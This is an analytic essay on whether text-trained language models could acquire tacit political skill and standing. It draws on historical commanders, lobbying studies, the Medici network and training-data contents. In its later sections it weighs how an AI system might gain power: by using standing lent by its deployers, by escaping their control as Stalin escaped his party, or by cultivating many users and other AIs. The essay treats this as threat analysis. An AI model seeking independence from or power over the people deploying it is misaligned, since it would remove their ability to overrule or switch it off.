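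Zhao Kuo's mother begged the king not to appoint him. In the version in the Chinese Text Project's *Mother of Zhao General Kuo*, she objected to his conduct, not his book-learning. Her husband had shared the king's gifts with his officers and befriended hundreds of people. Her son took the gifts home, looked for land and houses to buy, and received his officers so grandly that none dared look up at him. If she was right, he knew enough about tactics but could not win his officers' trust.

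Ma Su is a better example of a mistake by someone who learned strategy from books. In AD 228 Zhuge Liang, chief minister of the Chinese state of Shu, passed over experienced generals and gave Ma Su command of the leading force in an invasion of the rival state of Wei. Ma Su had governed towns and a district and loved to discuss strategy. At Jieting he camped on a hill, away from water. The Wei general Zhang He cut off his supply and routed him.

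Wang Ping, an officer who had grown up in the army and could recognise no more than ten written characters, had repeatedly warned Ma Su against his plan. This account comes from *Records of the Three Kingdoms* by Chen Shou, a former official of Shu who wrote about half a century later. A later history says that Chen's father was punished for the same defeat, so Chen may have had a grudge. The famous detail that Ma Su justified choosing the hill by quoting military maxims comes from a novel written more than a thousand years after the battle.

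Even this case is not a clean contrast between learning from practice and learning from text. Chen also reports that Wang Ping had people read histories aloud to him, understood their main points and discussed them sensibly. By one account, three years before Jieting, Ma Su advised Zhuge Liang to win over the people of the south rather than just storm their towns, and Zhuge did so successfully.

Machiavelli published *The Art of War* in 1521. According to the Italian storyteller Matteo Bandello, he spent more than two hours outside Milan, probably in 1526, trying to draw up 3,000 infantry in the order he had described in writing. Bandello says the commander Giovanni de' Medici then took over and did it in moments with the help of some drummers.

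Bandello claims to have been there, but he published the story in 1554, long after Machiavelli's death. It appears in the dedication to a tale that Machiavelli supposedly told at dinner afterwards. Forlesi (2022) cites a reading of the story as a parody of Machiavelli the military theorist, and discusses another of Bandello's tales as one of the earliest attacks on Machiavelli's morals. The militia that Machiavelli organised for Florence from 1506 is better evidence of his limits. It helped to retake Pisa in 1509 and broke when it faced Spanish veterans at Prato in 1512. But he had six years of practice running it, so he wasn't a man who knew only books.

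Before entering the Canadian parliament in 2006, Michael Ignatieff had been a professor at Harvard and had written the authorised biography of Isaiah Berlin, who argued in a talk that no science could supply political judgement. Ignatieff became leader of the Liberal Party. In the May 2011 election the Liberals fell from 77 seats to 34, their worst result up to then, and Ignatieff lost his own seat.

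In his memoir *Fire and Ashes* (2013), Ignatieff treats politics as a craft that a theorist has to learn by practising it. He writes that an intellectual can care about an idea for its own sake, while a politician has to ask whether its time has come. But he also blames his defeat on Conservative advertisements, which told voters that he was "just visiting" because he had lived abroad for most of his adult life. He says the advertisements cost him his standing, or right to a hearing, so his arguments no longer mattered. A defeated politician has reasons to blame his opponents' advertisements, but if Ignatieff is right, better judgement might not have saved him.

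In the same election, Jack Layton led the New Democratic Party to 103 seats, overtaking the Liberals. He had a doctorate in political science and had taught the subject, so his result is evidence against the simple conclusion that professors do badly in politics. He had also spent about two decades in Toronto city politics.

### Readers who succeeded

Cicero makes the strongest claim for books, in *Academic Questions*. In 74 BC the Roman politician Lucius Lucullus left for Asia to fight King Mithridates of Pontus. According to Cicero, Lucullus knew nothing about war when he set out, but he spent the journey questioning experts and reading accounts of great campaigns, and was "a perfect general" by the time he landed. He then won so often that Mithridates, by this account, judged him greater than any general he had read about. Cicero adds that precepts can never teach experience, but that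 Lucullus was too great a genius to need it and had an almost divine memory for facts.

Cicero exaggerated, because he was Lucullus's friend and wanted to show that a statesman could respectably study Greek philosophy. Lucullus had fought as a young officer in Rome's war against its Italian allies. According to Plutarch's *Life of Lucullus*, his commander in an earlier war against Mithridates sent him to collect ships, which took him to the king of Egypt. He later commanded a fleet in battle. He also had good soldiers to start with. According to *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, he took one legion from Italy and found four more in Asia, two of them hardy veterans who were prone to mutiny.

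Those veterans helped end his career as a commander. After years of victories his army refused to follow him any further, partly because he had never tried to win the soldiers' affection, and Pompey replaced him. Lucullus, like Zhao Kuo in his mother's account, was weakest at winning over his own soldiers, which reading about battles would hardly have taught him.

T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who helped lead the Arab revolt against the Ottoman Empire, read military theory as a student at Oxford. In *Seven Pillars of Wisdom* he describes lying ill in a tent in March 1917 and testing what he had read, including Clausewitz, against the war he was fighting. He had learned from the books that an army should seek out and destroy the enemy's main force. He decided that the Arabs should instead leave the Turkish garrison in Medina alone and keep raiding the railway that supplied it, so that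 the Turks would tie up troops defending both. He later urged the military writer Basil Liddell Hart to use him as an argument for more study of books and history.

Lawrence is the source for this account, and historians have questioned parts of it. He had also spent years on an archaeological dig in Syria, where he learned Arabic and managed local workmen, and then worked in military intelligence in Cairo. In the same letter to Liddell Hart, he says he knew the country's tribes, customs and language intimately and went among the enemy to learn about them. Books gave him a theory to question, but he could see where it failed because he knew the local conditions.

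Henry Kissinger wrote his doctoral thesis on the diplomats who rebuilt Europe after Napoleon, taught at Harvard, and became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. He then negotiated the opening to China and the disengagement of Israeli forces from those of Egypt and Syria. His critics dispute the results and the morality of much that he did, but few would call him unskilled at gaining influence. He also had some practice before taking office, having served in army counter-intelligence in occupied Germany, advised the politician Nelson Rockefeller for years, and helped to pass messages between Washington and Hanoi in 1967. And unlike Ignatieff, he had to win over one president rather than millions of voters.

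Kissinger says in his memoirs that leaders use up the intellectual capital they bring to office, because they learn to make decisions there but have little time to learn anything deeper. This view flatters professors, as Kissinger had been, but it agrees with part of Marius's complaint, that someone who starts studying only after taking office has left it too late.

Philopoemen, a general of the Achaean League, used all three of Polybius's methods. Plutarch reports in the *Life of Philopoemen* that he loved histories of Alexander the Great and a manual called the *Tactics* of Evangelus. He ignored the manual's diagrams and studied real terrain instead, discussing with his companions how a line of soldiers would stretch or bunch up near a ravine. He had joined raids into Spartan territory when young, and later went to Crete to gain more practice in war. Near Mantinea in 207 BC, the Spartan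 leader Machanidas broke part of Philopoemen's line and rode off in pursuit. Philopoemen let him go, saw that the Spartan infantry was now exposed, and destroyed it.

### Who gets into the stories

These cases show that reading does not guarantee success and that some well-read people have done very well. They cannot show whether reading helps, because that would require knowing how often leaders with different preparation failed.

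A scholar humiliated by a real soldier makes a better story than a veteran who loses a battle, so writers have more reason to remember the scholar's failure. Suppose that 20 generals learned mainly from books and 180 mainly from experience, and that 40% of each group suffered a disaster. Eight readers and 72 veterans would have failed. If chroniclers turned half of the readers' disasters into famous stories but only one in twenty of the veterans', there would be about four famous stories of each kind. Readers would then be a tenth of the generals but the subject of about half the stories, so anyone who judged by the stories would wrongly conclude that readers were far more likely to fail.

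Experienced commanders lose badly too, so a single defeat doesn't show that the way a commander learned was useless. Crassus had fought in Rome's civil war and crushed the slave revolt led by Spartacus before he led an army to destruction at Carrhae in 53 BC. Zhang He, who beat Ma Su, had decades of experience when he died in an ambush three years later.

Experience in high command was also rarer among the generals of successful armies than Marius's speech suggests. According to *Generalship and Knowledge in the Middle Roman Republic* (2024), most Roman generals were in effect amateurs. They were elected politicians who served for a year, occasionally longer, and many had commanded their army for only a few months when they first led it into battle. Rome conquered the Mediterranean under such men, though most had served for years in lower ranks and they had experienced soldiers under them.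 Still, it was normal for a Roman general to take command with little practice at commanding, and some of these amateurs must have been defeated regardless of what they had read.

The labels are also unreliable, because nearly everyone on both lists had some book learning and some practice, and storytellers choose which to emphasise once they know the result. Napoleon studied earlier commanders' campaigns and told officers to read them again and again, but he won so much and had so much practice that nobody calls him a book-taught general. If Ma Su had held Jieting, he might have become famous as a scholar who outwitted a veteran.

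A fair comparison would include everyone who took up a particular kind of command, whether or not they succeeded. It would record what each had read and practised beforehand, and compare people who led similar forces against similar opponents. To show whether reading substitutes for practice or only adds to it, the comparison would need some people who had mostly read, some who had mostly practised, some who had done both and some who had done neither.

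Rome could have provided a test of whether reading about strategy helped generals, because its two consuls usually drew lots for their commands. The draw would have helped to separate a general's preparation from the difficulty of his war, but hardly any record survives of what most consuls had read. A test would also need far more cases than the famous ones, which number about ten across both sides. If readers won 60% of their campaigns and non-readers 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 commanders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

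### Leaders with degrees

The nearest thing to a fair comparison is a study of leaders' schooling and economic growth. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) used data on more than 1,000 political leaders between 1875 and 2004 to test whether growth changed more when the departing leader was highly educated. They extended Jones and Olken's method to include departures through terminal illness.

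Roving Bandit's *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), a blog post on the paper, quotes the main figures. Annual growth fell by an average of 0.713 percentage points after a leader with a postgraduate qualification, such as a doctorate or a law degree, left, and by 0.05 points after a leader without one left. A loss of 0.713 points a year would leave a country about 3.5% poorer after five years than it would otherwise have been.

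Even if the timing of a leader's death is random, leaders who went to graduate school may have been cleverer or richer than the others, or have had abler colleagues. They also tend to govern different countries. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, studied more than 1,400 leaders and found that democracies were around 20% more likely to choose highly educated ones. So the fall in growth could reflect the loss of a talent that helped these leaders both to earn their degrees and to govern.

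Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reached the opposite conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They examined national leaders over the same period, members of the United States Congress, and Brazilian mayors whose accounts the government had audited at random. Leaders with college degrees did not preside over more prosperous countries, pass more bills or do better in elections, and they were no less likely to be corrupt. Besley's figures concern postgraduate qualifications, while Carnes and Lupu asked about college degrees, so both studies could be right if only advanced study matters. But the second study covers more kinds of office and result, which makes a large general benefit from education doubtful.

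Growth is also an odd measure of political skill, as the example of Mao showed. It is noisy too, and Easterly and Pennings found that average growth during a leader's tenure is largely useless as a measure of the leader's contribution. Votes are a more direct measure of political skill. *Do voters prefer educated candidates?*, a study of elections to the US House of Representatives from 2002 to 2012, found that more educated candidates won more votes than less educated opponents, contrary to Carnes and Lupu. But voters may take a degree as a sign of quality, in which case it would help even a candidate who had learned nothing from it.

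Even if these studies agreed, they would be weak evidence about learning strategy from text. A chemistry doctorate doesn't teach strategy, and law students practise arguing as well as read. Universities also introduce future politicians to one another, so graduates can benefit from connections as well as knowledge. Some leaders without degrees have read a great deal. Abraham Lincoln had less than a year of schooling in total, but as president he borrowed books on strategy from the Library of Congress. Almost all the leaders in these studies had also practised politics before taking office, so the data include almost no one who had learned only from text.

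### A few hundred books

How much we can learn about language models from these people depends on what they read as well as how much. Someone who reads 300 books on politics and war, each of 100,000 words, has read 30 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 110 million such books. Most of that text has nothing to do with politics or war, but if even one word in a thousand did, the model would have been trained on about 370 times as much text on the subject as the person had read.

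Zhao Kuo studied military books, and the consuls whom Marius mocked read treatises and histories. These were mostly precepts and accounts written after the events. None of them could have read thousands of letters, debates and transcripts written or recorded as people bargained, so their failures are weak evidence about what someone could learn from such records.

The successes of people who learned strategy from books are no better evidence about language models than the failures. Lucullus had served under other commanders before he studied war from books on his way to Asia, and Lawrence had managed workmen in Syria. Even the most sheltered scholar has quarrelled with relatives, kept secrets and caught people lying, and draws on that experience when reading. When such a reader understands why a general mistrusted an ally, only part of that understanding may come from the book. A model has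 to get the rest from pretraining. So even if Cicero's account of Lucullus were entirely true, it would not show that text is enough for a learner that starts with nothing else.

One warning from the Chinese cases does carry over to language models, because it concerns the people who make the appointments. Zhuge Liang often talked with Ma Su from morning until night and came away impressed, although Shu's founding emperor had warned him that Ma Su's words went beyond his abilities. Zhao Kuo won debates against his father. Both men could talk well about war, and their superiors took this as evidence that they could command an army. Someone who trusts a language model's political judgement after a long and impressive conversation is relying on the same kind of evidence.

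## How much of power is relationships and standing rather than knowledge?

When Lucullus's army refused to follow him any further, he still knew how to fight Mithridates but could no longer get his soldiers to do it. If most power depends on this kind of cooperation, a language model could learn everything politicians know and still have nobody willing to act on what it says. Studies of lobbyists and powerful families support a moderate version of this view. They show that contacts are worth a lot, but are less clear about how much of that value comes from trust and how much from knowledge.

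### Two doubts about intelligence

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Patel starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists do not run the world. Patel concludes that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

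Patel thinks that games such as Diplomacy and Go mislead us about what power depends on, because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private over a map of Europe before the First World War. Each begins with armies that obey their orders and that the other players recognise as theirs. The rules therefore give every player some standing at the start, while real politicians have to get it for themselves.

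Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

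His point about physicists proves little. Suppose that intelligence and power follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, which would make intelligence a large advantage. Someone who is one in a million for power would then, on average, be only in about the top 1% for intelligence. In a country of 300 million, more than two million people would be more intelligent than that person, including many physicists. Trump's office explains what he can do as president, but not why he won it and his rivals did not, so skill may matter more in gaining standing than in using it.

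Fukuyama's essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025) makes a similar argument about what governments and economies can achieve. He describes an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. The obstacles he lists include residents who don't want higher bills, unionised water workers who fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners who don't want their streets dug up, and a finance minister with other priorities. In many places, he adds, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

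That claim is too strong as stated. Some poor cities, such as Phnom Penh, have built good water systems, so people can sometimes overcome such obstacles. Fukuyama does not discuss whether the successful cities had more capable leaders, more money or weaker gangs.

Neither argument is strictly about tacit knowledge, and both fit the five-step argument awkwardly. The five-step argument concludes that a mind trained on text will be poor at gaining power, and Patel mostly offers a separate reason to think so. He weakens step 1, that gaining and keeping power takes skill, since authority that comes with an office takes less skill to hold. But he partly supports step 5, that the learner cannot get the skill in another way. He grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but says that training AI systems for tasks such as coding does little to produce them.

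Fukuyama also argues directly for the conclusion. He allows that a machine might understand the politics of water, which comes close to giving up steps 3 and 4, the claims that the knowledge is not in text and that a reader cannot reconstruct it. But he also says that people lack a plan for putting a water system in place in a particular city. Such a plan would be knowledge, and if nobody has written it down, his example gives some support to step 3.

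### What a senator's former aide has to sell

Suppose an aide works for a senator for ten years and then becomes a lobbyist. She knows facts about him, such as which donors he fears and that he never reads past the first page of a memo. She is probably also good at winning the confidence of people like him. And he trusts her, so he returns her calls. People would describe all three as her relationship with the senator, but a newcomer would have to acquire each one differently.

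A newcomer can look up facts about particular people or ask someone who knows them. Skill at building trust is at least partly tacit, but a newcomer may be able to learn it. The trust the aide already has is standing, which a newcomer has to earn, inherit, buy or borrow. Knowledge of particular people, skill and standing usually come together, because people learn about each other while building trust. So when a well-connected person succeeds, it is hard to tell which of the three explains the success.

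In a 2006 speech, John Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that many lobbyists were complete mysteries to members of Congress. Without a long-standing personal relationship, he said, members could not tell the honest ones from those who would mislead them. Members therefore have little way to tell a stranger's excellent argument from a dishonest one, at least until somebody has time to check.

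### Following the senator

Washington lobbyists who used to work in government often say that clients pay for their expertise, while critics say that they sell access to their old bosses. Comparing former aides with other lobbyists cannot show who is right, because former aides may be more capable or know more about Congress. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) looked at what happened when a senator left office. The senator's former aides still knew as much about tax law and Senate procedure, but their old boss could no longer help a client.

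Lobbyists who had been aides to a senator saw their revenue fall by 24% when the senator left office. In *The Power of K Street*, an earlier article on the same research, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and found that it lasted at least three years. The fall came suddenly when the senator left, so it was not just part of a decline that the senator and the former aides shared. It was larger when the politician was more senior. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an early version of the study, in which revenue also dropped for lobbyists connected to a small number of senators who left unexpectedly.

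This is good evidence that contacts matter, but the 24% drop in revenue does not isolate the value of standing. When a senator left office, a former aide's knowledge about that senator lost much of its value along with the senator's trust. The remaining 76% does not isolate expertise either, because the aide still knew other people in Congress. Revenue also reflects what clients will pay, which may differ from what lobbyists achieve for them.

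The slow recovery is perhaps more informative. After three years, these lobbyists had not made up for the lost connection, even though they knew how the Senate worked and had presumably won a senator's confidence once before. Any skill they had at building trust was a poor substitute for the trust they had built over years in a senator's office.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, and they treated donations as a sign of an existing relationship rather than a payment for influence. This measure is rough, since it identified only about 40% of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician.

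Bertrand and colleagues' main test used politicians who changed committees. If a congressman moves from health care to defence, a lobbyist who sells access to him should start working on defence, while one who sells knowledge of health care should stay with health care. The researchers counted the issues that were new to both the politician and the lobbyist after such a move. Each possible pair had an average of 0.16 such issues, and the number was between 17% and 77% higher for pairs with an earlier connection, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. Lobbyists followed politicians of their own party but not of the other party.

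Expertise mattered too. Bertrand and colleagues classed lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on the same issue. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. A politician who wanted information would have reason to make this exception for experts, because hearing experts with opposite biases makes it harder for either side to exaggerate. There would be no obvious reason to do so if the politician only wanted to trade favours.

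Lobbying clients paid 8% to 10% more for a job if someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more if someone was a relevant specialist. The average job cost $63,200, so a connection added about $5,000 to $6,300. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what individual lobbyists added to the price, specialists earned no premium.

These prices reflect scarcity, which is not always the same as importance. When an issue became popular in Congress, non-specialists started working on it and the specialists' earnings did not rise. Clients may need expertise as much as access but find expertise easier to get. If so, a language model that had learned policy from text would give them something they could already buy fairly cheaply.

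Neither study compares contacts with tacit skill. They mostly measure knowledge of policy and procedure, much of which is explicit. Well-connected lobbyists may also have more tacit skill, such as knowing when to press a senator and when to leave him alone. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that these lobbyists bring "reputation, credibility, or political savvy" to their work. Political savvy is a skill, so part of the premium on connections may be payment for tacit knowledge.

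### The Medici and their in-laws

The Medici took control of Florence in 1434 and dominated it for three centuries. Machiavelli attributed nearly everything in the city's recent history, good and bad, to the scheming of Cosimo de' Medici. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) give more of the credit to his family's position in the network of ties among Florence's elite. They used the historian Dale Kent's account to map marriages, business partnerships, loans and other ties among 92 leading families.

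The Medici's supporters and their opponents, whom Padgett and Ansell call the oligarchs, had about the same median family wealth, roughly 21,000 florins, but different patterns of ties. The oligarchs had intermarried so much that too many families had a claim to lead, and each heard conflicting advice from its relatives. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another, or to the rest of the elite, except through the Medici. The Medici married into old patrician families and did business with newly risen ones, and these two groups of supporters despised each other.

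Padgett and Ansell measured how much each side's marriage network depended on a few central families. On this standard measure, the Medici party scored 0.36 and the oligarchs 0.18. Of the families whose ties to the elite ran through the Medici, 93% joined the Medici party.

In September 1434 Rinaldo Albizzi, the leader of Florence's oligarchs, told his allies to bring troops to a piazza so they could seize the government. Only some came, and they looked around, consulted each other and began to drift away while Rinaldo tried to fetch more. The Medici's supporters gathered at once to defend the government, although Cosimo de' Medici was in exile in Venice. The city soon called him home.

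Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo did not plan this network. The oligarchs had largely kept the Medici from marrying patrician neighbours, so they married patricians from other parts of the city. In the 1420s war taxes threatened to ruin the newly risen families, who begged their patrician neighbours for help. The oligarchs had united against these families, and only the Medici were free to respond.

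Cosimo then learned to use what he had. He rarely spoke in public, held office only briefly, and ended meetings by promising to look into the matter, so both groups of supporters could believe he was on their side. When Neri Capponi, another leading Florentine, asked him to speak more clearly, Cosimo told him, "Learn my language!" Padgett and Ansell add that this style would not work for just anyone, since people would soon have stopped visiting a minor banker who gave vague answers.

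The Medici are a single case, and it is hard to verify that nobody planned their rise. Cosimo hid his intentions, so we would expect to find no recorded plan even if he had one. The family also seems to have become more deliberate over time. All four Medici marriages that Padgett and Ansell date to 1430–1434 were with families from Santo Spirito, a part of the city that the oligarchs had neglected.

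Padgett and Ansell's study also shows how much a reader can learn about relationships from records. They think that nobody in Florence, including Cosimo, could see the whole network that their diagram shows. Someone who had studied the diagram would have known things about the city's elite that its members did not, but that knowledge would not have given them marriage ties to the elite.

### A relative in Congress

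People can inherit standing as well as earn it. About 9% of members of the US Congress between 1789 and 1996 had a relative who had entered before them. But they may have inherited talent rather than contacts, so Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, tested whether holding office itself makes a politician's relatives more likely to enter Congress later. They compared members of the House who barely won their first re-election with members who barely lost it. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups should have had equally talented families.

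Among those who won by less than 2.5 percentage points, 8.2% (about 22 of 267) later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6% (about nine of 253) of those who lost by less than that. These numbers are small, but the gap remained when the researchers included less close races. They estimate that serving more than one term roughly doubles the chance that a relative will later enter Congress.

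So longer-serving members passed on something other than the talent their families already had. Dal Bó and colleagues do not separate the effects of contacts, a well-known name, money and know-how, but they do compare members who followed a relative into Congress with other members. Those who followed a relative were less likely to have held public office before, so practice in lower offices does not explain their success. They were also more likely to represent the state where they were born, and they were less common where the parties competed closely. In a safe state, a candidate mainly needs the support of party insiders, who may favour a family they know.

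Tacit knowledge could still be part of what politicians pass on to their relatives. The child of a long-serving congressman hears more political talk at dinner than the child of someone who lost after one term, and may learn from it, as William Pitt perhaps did. But even among the narrow winners, more than nine in ten had no relative follow them into Congress.

### Borrowed standing

A language model with no standing of its own could use someone else's. When a minister's secretary calls a government department, officials answer because of the minister's standing. A politician or company could likewise let a model negotiate, send instructions and make promises on their behalf, and people would have the same reason to cooperate with the model.

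The evidence that this would work is indirect. Standing can already be bought to some extent, since a client with no friends in Congress can hire a lobbyist who has some. Cosimo often acted through deputies, whom people presumably obeyed because of him. But both cases involve people trusting other people, so we can't infer from them how far anyone would trust a machine.

In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, Fukuyama predicts that we will delegate too much authority to machines. His prediction is opinion rather than evidence, but it is consistent with his essay on water. A machine may be unable to overrule the water workers' union by itself, but a mayor with the authority to do so could delegate it to the machine.

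Borrowed standing lasts only as long as the lender has it and is willing to lend it. The former Senate aides lost a quarter of their revenue when the senators they had worked for left office. A mayor who lends standing to an AI system can also switch it off or overrule its promises. Borrowed standing could therefore help AI systems be politically effective, but it would help them less in taking power from the people who deploy them.

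People who are given authority can sometimes keep it without the support of those who gave it to them. Stalin, Patel's example of extreme power, held an administrative post that the Communist Party had given him. He used it to promote his own supporters until the party could no longer remove him. This took political skill, so an AI system that was given authority might still fail to make itself independent in this way because it lacked tacit knowledge.

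### Talking to everyone at once

An AI system might also build its own standing by dealing with far more people than any politician can. An MP who has 20 serious conversations a day, 300 days a year, has 6,000 a year. A widely used language model can hold that many at once, and could help each person with something that matters to them.

There is little evidence that having more ties brings power. More ties do seem to help lobbyists earn more: in Bertrand's study, those connected to at least five politicians earned roughly 6% to 10% more than those with fewer connections. But the oligarchs of Florence had many ties to one another and lost to a party whose members had few, so the pattern of ties may matter more than the number.

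A popular language model has a pattern of ties rather like the Medici's, because its users deal with it separately and mostly do not know one another. But its ties are much weaker. A family that had married into the Medici, or owed Cosimo money, stood to lose a great deal by deserting him. Someone who likes a model's tax advice loses almost nothing by ignoring its advice on how to vote. Users can also publish their conversations with a model, whereas Cosimo's two groups of supporters rarely met to compare what he had told them.

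AI systems might rely mainly on each other rather than on people. A commenter on Patel's essay argued that AI systems can communicate with one another far more easily than with people, and that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share its memories. Patel's automated firms would have some of this advantage, since they would not need to win the loyalty of a human workforce. They would still need customers, banks and courts to deal with them, but they could earn much of the trust this requires as other new companies do, by delivering what they promise.

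## How could a model learn from text a skill that nobody wrote down?

An AI system that had earned people's trust would still have to judge which rebels are bluffing. According to step 4 of the argument from tacit knowledge, a learner with only text cannot reconstruct that judgement if nobody wrote it down. The main reply is that text contains more than its writers meant to include. A whip may be unable to explain how he spots a bluff, but any of his messages that survive can still show how he responds to one, and a language model learns by predicting messages like his.

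### Predicting the next message

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, written p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Pretraining makes the following sum as small as possible over the whole body of text:

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A term in the formula is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Anyone predicting a negotiator's next message will do better by working out what she wants and knows, even though the formula doesn't refer to intentions or power.

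Suppose the training text includes thousands of exchanges between ministers and trade unions, each ending when the union accepts or rejects a final offer. Half the unions have almost run out of strike pay, and they accept 90% of the time. The other half have plenty of money and accept 10% of the time. No letter mentions the strike fund. If a model can't tell the two kinds of union apart, its best prediction is a 50% chance of acceptance every time, which gives an average log loss of one bit per exchange (using base-2 logarithms). Now suppose that unions short of money reply faster and ask more questions about dates, and that these signs let a model identify the kind of union correctly 80% of the time. It can then predict the outcome with 74% confidence, and its average loss falls to 0.83 bits. If it could always tell them apart, its loss would be 0.47 bits. Training therefore favours any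 change to the network that helps it track the strike fund, even though no one described the signs.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the general form of this reasoning. If θ is something the writer knows or intends and the model cannot see, the best prediction of a fourth word from the first three is an average over the possible values of θ:

P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃)

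Developers train the model only on the left-hand side, but a network that gets it right has to behave as if it had estimated θ from the earlier words.

There is some evidence that networks can learn things from text that nobody wrote down. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Halfway through a new article, he could read the author's type from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. When he set those numbers to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what the model wrote fitted that type.

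Real text gave a similar result. Andreas describes an experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Andreas also gave a story to GPT-3, a 2020 model that OpenAI later trained to follow instructions. In the story, Syd eats a colleague's lunch and wants to keep the colleague from noticing. The model had Syd refill the lunchbox from the vending machine, so it could at least connect a wish to deceive with a plan to do it.

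Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of what writers believe and want. Telling three kinds of author apart is also far easier than telling a wavering MP from one who is pretending to waver. Most of a message is predictable from grammar and topic, so picking up a subtle cue about someone's intentions improves a model's total score very little. A model will probably learn such a cue only if it matters in a great deal of text. Pretraining also rewards predicting a blunder as much as predicting a brilliant move. It rewards a model for anticipating negotiators, which is a large part of negotiating well, but not for getting a good deal.

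### Emails, tapes and debates

The argument that a model can learn unwritten skills by predicting text depends more on records of people using those skills than on written advice. To predict the next line of a real negotiation, a model has to learn what negotiators do, including when they ignore the standard advice and how the other side responds. A negotiation handbook teaches it less about this, because the model can predict the next line by learning what advisers usually say.

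Many records of political work are public. Richard Nixon's taping system recorded about 3,700 hours of conversation in the White House and his other offices between 1971 and 1973, and archivists have released most of it. WikiLeaks published about 250,000 American diplomatic cables in 2010 and 2011, and the State Department has long published older ones. Regulators investigating the energy company Enron released hundreds of thousands of its staff's emails, including those of lobbyists who dealt with Californian politicians during the state's power crisis. Parliaments also publish their debates, and some politicians publish their diaries.

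Some of this material is certainly in training data. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists the 22 sources of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They include the Enron emails, the proceedings of the European Parliament, American court opinions and a large set of pirated books. Developers trained several models on the Pile, including GPT-J, the model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) also lists the Enron emails and the European Parliament proceedings in the training data for two Arabic and English models.

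Later collections contain more politics. *Pile of Law* (2022) includes about eight gigabytes of hearings from the US Congress and several thousand United Nations speeches. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes British House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards, Lords debates from 1999, documents from the US Government Publishing Office, and books published before 1929. Some of the books come from Project Gutenberg, whose library includes the diary in which Samuel Pepys recorded his career as a naval official. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile.

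Neither the Pile nor the Common Pile lists the White House tapes or the leaked cables as a source. Some of this material is probably in models' training data anyway, because transcripts of the tapes and copies of the cables are on ordinary web pages. Nobody outside the companies can easily check how much, because far less is public about the training data of the leading models of 2026 than about these two collections.

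The documented traces come mostly from the public side of politics. In a parliamentary debate or a hearing, speakers address voters and journalists as well as each other, and they have often settled the result beforehand. Records of these events are good material for learning how politicians attack, evade and justify themselves, but poor material for learning how a whip persuades a rebel. The Enron emails are the main documented exception, and Biderman and colleagues note that the Pile's other sources typically contain no emails. They also report shuffling the Pile's documents into random order. If each email counts as one document, a message and its reply may appear together only when the reply quotes the message, which would remove much of the back-and-forth that makes a trace useful.

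### What the tutors did not say

The most direct evidence on whether a model can turn traces into know-how comes from maths tutoring. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used real exchanges between tutors and primary-school pupils. Each exchange stopped at a pupil's mistake and came with the reply a novice tutor had sent and the reply an expert teacher would have sent instead. The team gave 320 exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. GPT-4o produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort at the start of the reply. The team compared this guidance with a three-step framework that other researchers had built by interviewing four expert tutors about how they decide what to say.

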